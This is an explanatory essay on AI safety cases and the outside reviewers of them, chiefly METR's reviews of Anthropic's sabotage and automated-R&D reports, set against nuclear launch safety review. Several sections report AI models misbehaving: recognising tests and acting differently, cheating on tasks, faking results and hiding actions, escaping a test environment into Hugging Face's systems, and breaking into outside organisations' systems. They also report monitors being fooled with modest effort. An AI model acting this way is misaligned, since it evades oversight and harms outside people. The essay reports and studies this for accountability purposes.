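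When Google judges whether the risk of a model being misused is acceptable, it may consider what rival models can already do. This is partly reasonable because someone who wants help with an attack can use a rival's model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can make the next one look safer even though the world is no safer. A launch reviewer, by contrast, would still count all the plutonium on a rocket if another rocket had carried the same amount.

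The April 2026 version also changed how Google handles scheming. Previously, a model reached a critical level if it had enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control." The new version keeps that definition but makes it a "tracked" level, which requires periodic risk assessments but no safety case. The new version is stricter in one respect. In 2025 Google had set no explicit conditions for accepting the risk from such a model, but now either safeguards must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or Google must judge the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. So if a model becomes too capable for an inability argument like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google can use a trust argument instead.

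Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses the model against both kinds of level. It adds a broader assessment of the risk of losing control, with a list of key assumptions, and an assessment of the model's alignment that covers cheating and overreach. Google therefore now examines what its models tend to do as well as what they can do.

According to METR, the second version of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. This requires something like a safeguards argument, whatever OpenAI calls it.

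The version of Anthropic's policy that METR surveyed also matched stronger safeguards to higher thresholds, though the company has since changed the policy. Anthropic explains its reasoning in risk reports, which serve much of the purpose of a safety case, including a 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

### How does a safety case compare with a nuclear safety analysis report?

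Each part of a nuclear safety analysis report has some counterpart in AI, but the counterparts get weaker toward the end of the analysis.

| Nuclear safety analysis report | Closest AI counterpart | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of accidents | Threat models, such as a model sabotaging code or helping someone make a weapon | A structured list of causes and severity, with reasons to think it is complete |
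| Probabilities | Rough estimates for some kinds of misuse | Published odds of a disaster |
| Source term | The amount of dangerous help or action that gets past the safeguards | An agreed unit of measurement |
| Consequences | Broad categories such as "severe harm" | Expected deaths or damage in each scenario |
| Uncertainty | Safety margins, error bars on test scores, lists of defeaters | A range for the overall risk |

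AI developers have made the most progress on the list of accidents. To study hacking, Google examined more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. It asked experts what resources each stage had required and how much AI might reduce them. Launch analysts break accidents into steps in a similar way. The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was less systematic. Barrett and colleagues found that it described its three kinds of sabotage informally, without rating how likely or severe each was.

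The source term, or radioactive release, is harder to match to something in AI. For misuse, the nearest equivalent is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers can sometimes measure this directly. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Google studied 610 people to see how far its models could change beliefs and behavior. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than written flashcards on most measures, but its difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

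Launch analysts can estimate illness from a source term, but AI developers have no comparable way to turn a gain in laboratory skill into an expected number of deaths. Google does try to estimate harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but it calls these estimates "highly uncertain" and uses them mainly to set priorities. It does not try to estimate the risks of automating AI research numerically because it has no historical data.

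Without probabilities, nobody could apply a rule like NSPM-20's dose guidelines to an AI model. Capability thresholds are closer to the older limits on how many curies a spacecraft could carry without the President's approval. They measure how much danger is present but give little indication of how likely it is to cause harm. They are still useful for deciding which systems need closer review, and NSPM-20 uses the size of the radioactive source in the same way. But deciding whether a system is safe enough requires at least a rough estimate of the probability of harm.

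Giving no number can also be better than giving a false one. NASA's estimate that a shuttle booster would fail once in 100,000 flights looked precise but was badly wrong. An AI developer that published a 1-in-10-million risk estimate today would have little more evidence to support it. NASA's number, however, gave reviewers a specific claim to dispute, and they could compare it with the record of earlier rockets.

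### Why is it hard to show that an ability is missing?

One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon.

Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge in the stealth and situational awareness tests. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 50. If people then gave it similar work 10,000 times, it would succeed about 100 times. Failing all 50 attempts shows only that the success rate is probably below 6 percent, by the rule of thumb for clean records, and only for that task with those tools.

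Better tools can raise the rate without any change to the model. Developers try to allow for this by testing with good supporting software and leaving a safety margin, but they cannot be sure they have found a model's limits. Anthropic acknowledged in its pilot report that it was not highly confident it had drawn out its models' full ability to deceive and sabotage.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. Google's stealth tests and the outside testers' tests used an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google checked that the final version was not materially more capable, so the difference was probably small.

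### Do models behave differently when they recognize a test?

Unlike a fuel capsule, an AI model might behave better, or hide an ability, if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognize evaluations. It provides a way to measure how easily models spot a given test, so that developers can check their own tests.

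Researchers look for this recognition in what a model writes and in its internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was on during a test of web research, and that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such counts are a minimum, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

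Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that a model could recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. At the best layer of each model, it scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier may have partly detected differences in style between the two sets of prompts, so this result does not prove that the models understood they were being tested or acted on that understanding.

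It is less clear how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a November study of models controlling robots in simulation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. The two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct response to the test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, but then poured it. The gap could also have another cause. For example, a task that looks like a test may be more obviously dangerous, and a model might refuse it for that reason.

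*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Experiments that directly change whether a model recognizes a test are more informative than comparisons between episodes, and they have found an effect in some cases. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

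Arguments that a model is trustworthy are the most vulnerable to the model recognizing that it is being tested. To defeat a test of whether it is incapable of something, a model has to deliberately perform below its ability, but to pass a test of trustworthiness it only has to behave well when it thinks it is being checked, which a trustworthy model would do too. Training can make the two kinds of model harder to tell apart. OpenAI found that training against scheming reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

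Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model often mentioned being tested, which made the results unreliable.

Hua and colleagues have a partial remedy. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had created the behavior themselves, but a developer examining a new model would not know. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a tester who can only send prompts and read the answers cannot use it.

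## What have outside reviewers of AI safety cases found?

Outside reviewers have usually agreed with AI developers that a model posed little risk of catastrophe, but have often found the written argument weak. They have corrected facts, exposed gaps in the reasoning and gotten developers to rewrite some claims. No published review appears to have stopped or delayed a release, partly because the model was usually in use before the review began.

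### What did METR find in Anthropic's pilot report?

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. According to the report, the company was practicing for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic published two reviews at the same time, one by its own staff and one by METR.

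METR received a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on August 20 and worked on it with the company until late October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full text, including passages it removed from the public version, and a draft of its internal review. It also shared samples from earlier tests of the models' behavior and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

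METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's own assessment depended on. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, so METR wanted to know whether training had pushed the models to make it look innocent. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. The company revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem.

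A reviewer's follow-up question led Anthropic to discover that it had gotten a fact about its own models wrong. METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown, and it judged the company's argument mostly on evidence that the company had supplied.

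METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It mainly disputed Anthropic's argument that any dangerous motive would show because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a motive may not be a complex task. A model could learn during training to act on a bad goal, or to recognize a test, without writing anything about it. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

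Anthropic had also not explained its basis for deciding how complicated sabotage would have to be to succeed. METR thought current models might be able to undermine safety research or corrupt another model's training data if nobody took precautions.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 are new. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems by revising its report. The changes came too late to affect the release of either model, but METR also made recommendations for later reports. It advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, because a lack of known incidents is stronger evidence of safety when people have searched for them thoroughly.

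### Why did METR accept the case for Claude Opus 4.6?

METR's next review began on February 11, 2026, when Anthropic sent it a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR updated its review the next day. METR published both versions of its review and tells readers to rely on the first, which assesses Anthropic's original report.

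The March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drops two significant issues and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revisions. One of the significant issues was Anthropic's assumption that misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers do not want) would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR pointed out that other stages of training could cause it too. METR had also asked Anthropic to say more clearly, ideally in a testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

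Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and not all of the answers strengthened its case. One experiment measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

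METR had two major disagreements with the revised report, the first about the tests of the model's behavior. METR expected the model to recognize that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a software task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

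The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted that five of the 16 had at first answered differently, with three calling it likely and two thinking it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them.

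METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible." It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability coming to light. A reviewer working before the release could not have had this evidence, and launch reviewers never have an equivalent because the launch decision comes before the flight.

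### Why did METR call one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate?

METR's harshest published criticism was of a different argument about the same model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and any less capable model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field, including AI itself. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

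A staff survey was again the weak point. METR objected that Anthropic had asked too few people, given them too few answers to choose from and framed the questions badly. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR also faulted Anthropic's reasoning for not allowing for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

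METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. If the original report had been the only evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. That review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support inadequate. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but the same survey could have produced the same answers about a more dangerous model.

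METR later returned to the question of research speed with much better access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that between August and October, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the tests.

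METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out in November, almost four months after July 15.

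METR could also compare the private version with the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up in its research that fell short of doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two, and only a reader of both versions could have noticed the omission.

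Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning about the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

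Reviewers got better access for one review, but not for all of them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report using only the company's internal version of the report, and in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* they call their review relatively lightweight. They did not change any conclusions when Anthropic checked the review before publication. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its argument in that section is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR had raised this doubt in both of its sabotage reviews, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to include it.

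### Can outsiders review a safety case from published documents?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had far less to work with than METR. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, on the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what its main claim meant before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues published the results in April 2026, 11 months after the safety case and long after the case's four-month horizon had passed.

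The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, a standard way to counter a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. Each member first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. The team then made its own list of ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm, searched every step of the argument for defeaters and built three counterarguments.

The reviewers objected mainly to the premise that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to get past ordinary oversight. They cited two accidents as counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes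 and cost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop someone who had access to an important system and wasn't hiding anything.

The examples are less decisive than they look. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion. Both events were also mistakes, which may be harder for a check to catch than sabotage because the person responsible has no bad intentions to reveal.

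But the CrowdStrike outage weakens the premise, because it shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous harm before anyone can reverse it. A model trying to cause harm this way would have to hide its purpose only until someone accepted the change. It would not need to deceive people for months or cover its tracks afterward, so DeepMind's tests of exceptional stealth may have tested for more stealth than a saboteur would need.

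DeepMind could reply that it meant something worse than a computer outage. Elsewhere it had described severe harm as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity." The safety case itself did not define the term, however, and this was one of several things that the reviewers needed and could not find:

- what decision the safety case was supposed to inform, and whether Google had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research
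- a definition of severe harm
- a description of the system, including whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards
- a description of where the model would be used, by which teams and under what oversight, and whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- the analysis of hazards and risks behind the argument, and the safety requirements that followed from it
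- an explanation of why the doubts that DeepMind itself had listed were acceptable

Some of these documents may exist inside Google. Reviewers of a nuclear launch would expect to find most of the equivalent documents in the safety analysis report. Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this material themselves. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing before spending more time on it.

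The reviewers also found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not proved that the model performed to its full ability in the tests. The reviewers thought behavioral tests alone could never give enough assurance for a system that might cause severe harm, and they also wanted evidence about how the company had developed and managed the model.

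The reviewers may have held this document to too strict a standard, because they judged it as the basis for a deployment decision without knowing whether anyone had used it that way. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, which made the review possible, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. The main text of the review includes no reply from DeepMind to the objections.

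### What did METR find inside four companies?

A reviewer of a safety case starts from an argument that the developer chose to write. In early 2026, METR instead started from how companies were using AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

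For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full chain of thought. Each also shared nonpublic information about the model's abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources.

The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to shut down. It predicted that this limit would weaken substantially within months. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

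METR also had evidence from a direct test of Anthropic's safeguards, in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR's progress report (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plot almost immediately if they had seen them. METR therefore inferred that current models would find it very hard to succeed. That inference assumes that models write down their plans where monitors can read them, which METR had questioned in its first review of Anthropic.

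METR wrote the public report, and the companies had no right to approve it, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But the companies decided which of their nonpublic information METR could include, and until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left the study without the public finding out. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections in response.

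METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main findings. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Readers can therefore learn that oversight of agents at some leading companies had serious weaknesses, but they cannot easily tell which company was worst.

### What happened when agents left their test environments?

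On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated for several days on an unapproved message board. The incident closely resembled the small rogue deployment that METR had called plausible two months earlier.

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI independently investigating how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, five weeks after the disclosure. METR stated that the report notes any redactions by OpenAI that were important to the report's conclusions.

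OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

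That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, but it missed others. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August because it was gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

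The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model in February and March, neither it nor Anthropic knew that a version of the model had already broken into someone's systems. The lack of major incidents in public use had partly reassured METR. METR was right that there had been none, since this incident happened in a test, but the incident would probably have mattered to a review of whether the model took harmful actions on its own. METR had this kind of event in mind in 2025 when it urged Anthropic to search harder for incidents.

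Outside testers have caused incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. Outside testers can catch a developer's mistakes, but they also need their own safety precautions when they run dangerous tests.

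Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to what the company calls motivated reasoning by the models. An independent investigator could be most useful in judging how much each cause contributed, because a developer might prefer to blame a badly configured test, which is easier to fix than a badly behaved model.

On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for such an investigation. Anthropic says that METR will have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. METR's findings do not appear to be public yet. METR has also called more generally for independent investigations of the root causes of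 such incidents, which would establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards running.

### Did any review come early enough to change a release?

METR has tested some models' abilities before release, but it was not reviewing a finished safety case. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. Based partly on evidence from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

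METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Anthropic also provided the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, almost seven weeks before they were published, and are based on an early snapshot of the model (METR, 2026). METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. Anthropic could edit METR's summaries for both models before METR signed off on the final text.

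These assessments came in time to influence a release, but there is no public sign that any of them did. They could have made Anthropic's managers more confident or led to unannounced changes. The absence of a refusal is hard to interpret, as it is in the record of nuclear launch approvals.

Internal tests and an accident have had a more visible effect on OpenAI's schedule than any outside review has had on a developer's. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on August 7 it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after its own evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. Later that month, after the Hugging Face incident, the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also delayed a model's release and cited a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily.

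The outside reviewers mostly found ordinary problems. METR found a wrong answer about training and a survey response in the wrong column. It also found that five employees had changed their minds and that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation. Barrett and colleagues questioned a premise that DeepMind had supported mainly by comparing models with employees. The reviewers found these problems by reading closely and asking for details, which takes far less equipment than Sandia's rocket sled tests. People inside the companies could have found them too, and in some cases they had listed the same doubts and gone ahead.

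Reviews of this kind can also be fast. METR wrote the first draft of its Opus 4.6 review in two weeks, though it already knew Anthropic's earlier report. A developer could fit such a review in before a release if it had the safety case ready in time.

An earlier review would have had less evidence, however. METR could have run its own tests of Opus 4.6 before the release, but it could not have known how the model would behave in weeks of public use. METR says it would have been less confident about sabotage. It might not have agreed with Anthropic at all about automated research, in which case the company would have had to strengthen its argument or release the model over METR's objection.

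## How independent are the reviewers of AI developers?

METR, the main outside reviewer of AI developers, takes no money from the companies it reviews, and Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic still chooses its reviewers, decides what they can see and can end the arrangement, and other leading developers promise less.

### How can anyone tell whether a reviewer is independent?

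Sandia met the usual definition of an independent reviewer in the 1960s even though it reported to the office that wanted the reactor built, so that definition is too easy to meet.

Reviewers have more trouble passing more specific tests of independence. A developer that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, and a reviewer that needs the developer's money has a reason to be lenient. Limited access and time restrict what a reviewer can find. If the developer controls publication, the public may see only the favorable findings, and if nobody has to respond to the findings, the developer can ignore them.

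| Question | Sandia, 1960s | INSRB | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division | Member agencies appoint the board; the sponsor chairs the review group | Anthropic | The institute, if the developer agrees |
| Who pays? | The Commission | The government; the sponsor and NASA agree on the cost | Donors, though developers provide free use of their models | The British government |
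| What can it see and test? | The design, plus its own ground and flight tests | The sponsor's analysis, plus small calculations of its own | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever the developer agrees to provide |
| For how long? | Three years before launch | From early design until launch | Two to 11 weeks per review | Varies by model |
| Who controls publication? | Its assessments went to the Commission | Its report goes to the sponsor; a minority report also goes to the White House | METR, after any redactions by Anthropic | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
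| Who must respond? | Nobody, under any formal rule | The official who approves the launch must consider the report | Nobody | Nobody, as a general rule |

The launch board and METR have nearly opposite strengths. The agency flying a mission has a lot of influence over the board's review, but the agency's head has to consider the board's report before approving the launch. METR takes no money from the developer and publishes its own findings, but no official has to read them before a model is released.

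Public funding protects government institutes from commercial pressure but not from political pressure. The British institute belongs to the department that also promotes the country's AI industry, a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing models under voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. An institute that relies on such agreements can criticize a developer's models, but it cannot compel the developer to provide access.

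### How much can METR see and publish?

METR's terms have changed a lot in a year. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the 2025 pilot report on sabotage and asked METR whether the removals were justified. This check is useful because a company could otherwise hide an embarrassing fact by calling it commercially sensitive.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under stricter terms when they reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it, but did neither. An unused veto can still affect what a reviewer writes, and outsiders would not normally learn of a review the company blocked.

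On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access." The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders examine the private evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

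Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR has the right to disclose that the company made them and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR used that right three weeks later in its heavily redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The time METR gets also varies, from about two weeks for some reviews to 11 weeks for its study of research speed. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring system by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. AI reviewers do not need Sandia's three years or its rocket sleds, but in two weeks they can do little more than read an argument closely, ask questions and run a few tests.

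Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat most of METR's work there. A second team with the same access could, and the public would learn more from disagreement between the two teams than from a longer report by either.

### Who pays for the reviews?

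METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Because the institute helps fund METR, the two are not entirely separate checks, although neither depends on a developer for its income.

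The companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models. METR uses them for evaluations, research and its own engineering. If a company stopped providing them, METR could presumably buy tokens for the company's public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in donation commitments in six months. A much larger sum is expected from inside the industry. In September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI from inside the companies that make it. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their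 alignment and testing safeguards.

Accenture is a less independent reviewer than METR. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that AI is safe to use. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but the part that does the evaluating might not. Anthropic acknowledged in the September announcement that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

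Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to AI developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

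Anthropic's policy now bars some of these ties. Reviewers in its formal process, and everyone above them in their organization, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They also may not live with anyone who works there or have a family or romantic relationship with them. The rule does not cover friendships, shared offices or past employment. The field is so small that banning all of those might leave no qualified reviewers, but METR could at least move out of the shared building.

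### When must Anthropic get an outside review?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has redacted the report so heavily that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report is significantly redacted.

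Because both conditions have to hold, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model just short of the threshold without having to show the full version to any outsider. This gap may already matter, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in the fall was close to a doubling, though it does not measure quite the same thing as the policy's threshold. In July the company had also clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if other factors slowed progress enough to cancel out the boost from AI.

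Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, criticized the policy's narrow trigger for review when an earlier version came out in February. They wrote that without broader review, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework." Anthropic had argued that no well-established organizations existed to do such reviews, and they replied that it could help create some by committing to work with them. The deals with METR and Accenture partly address that objection, but neither changes when the policy requires a review.

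Once a review is required, the rules are fairly strong:

- Reviewers must know how to evaluate dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead.
- They should not belong to a team whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.
- They receive the whole report apart from anything the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. If several organizations split the work, at least one must see each section.
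- Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether the redactions were justified and whether they hid anything important to a disagreement.
- They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

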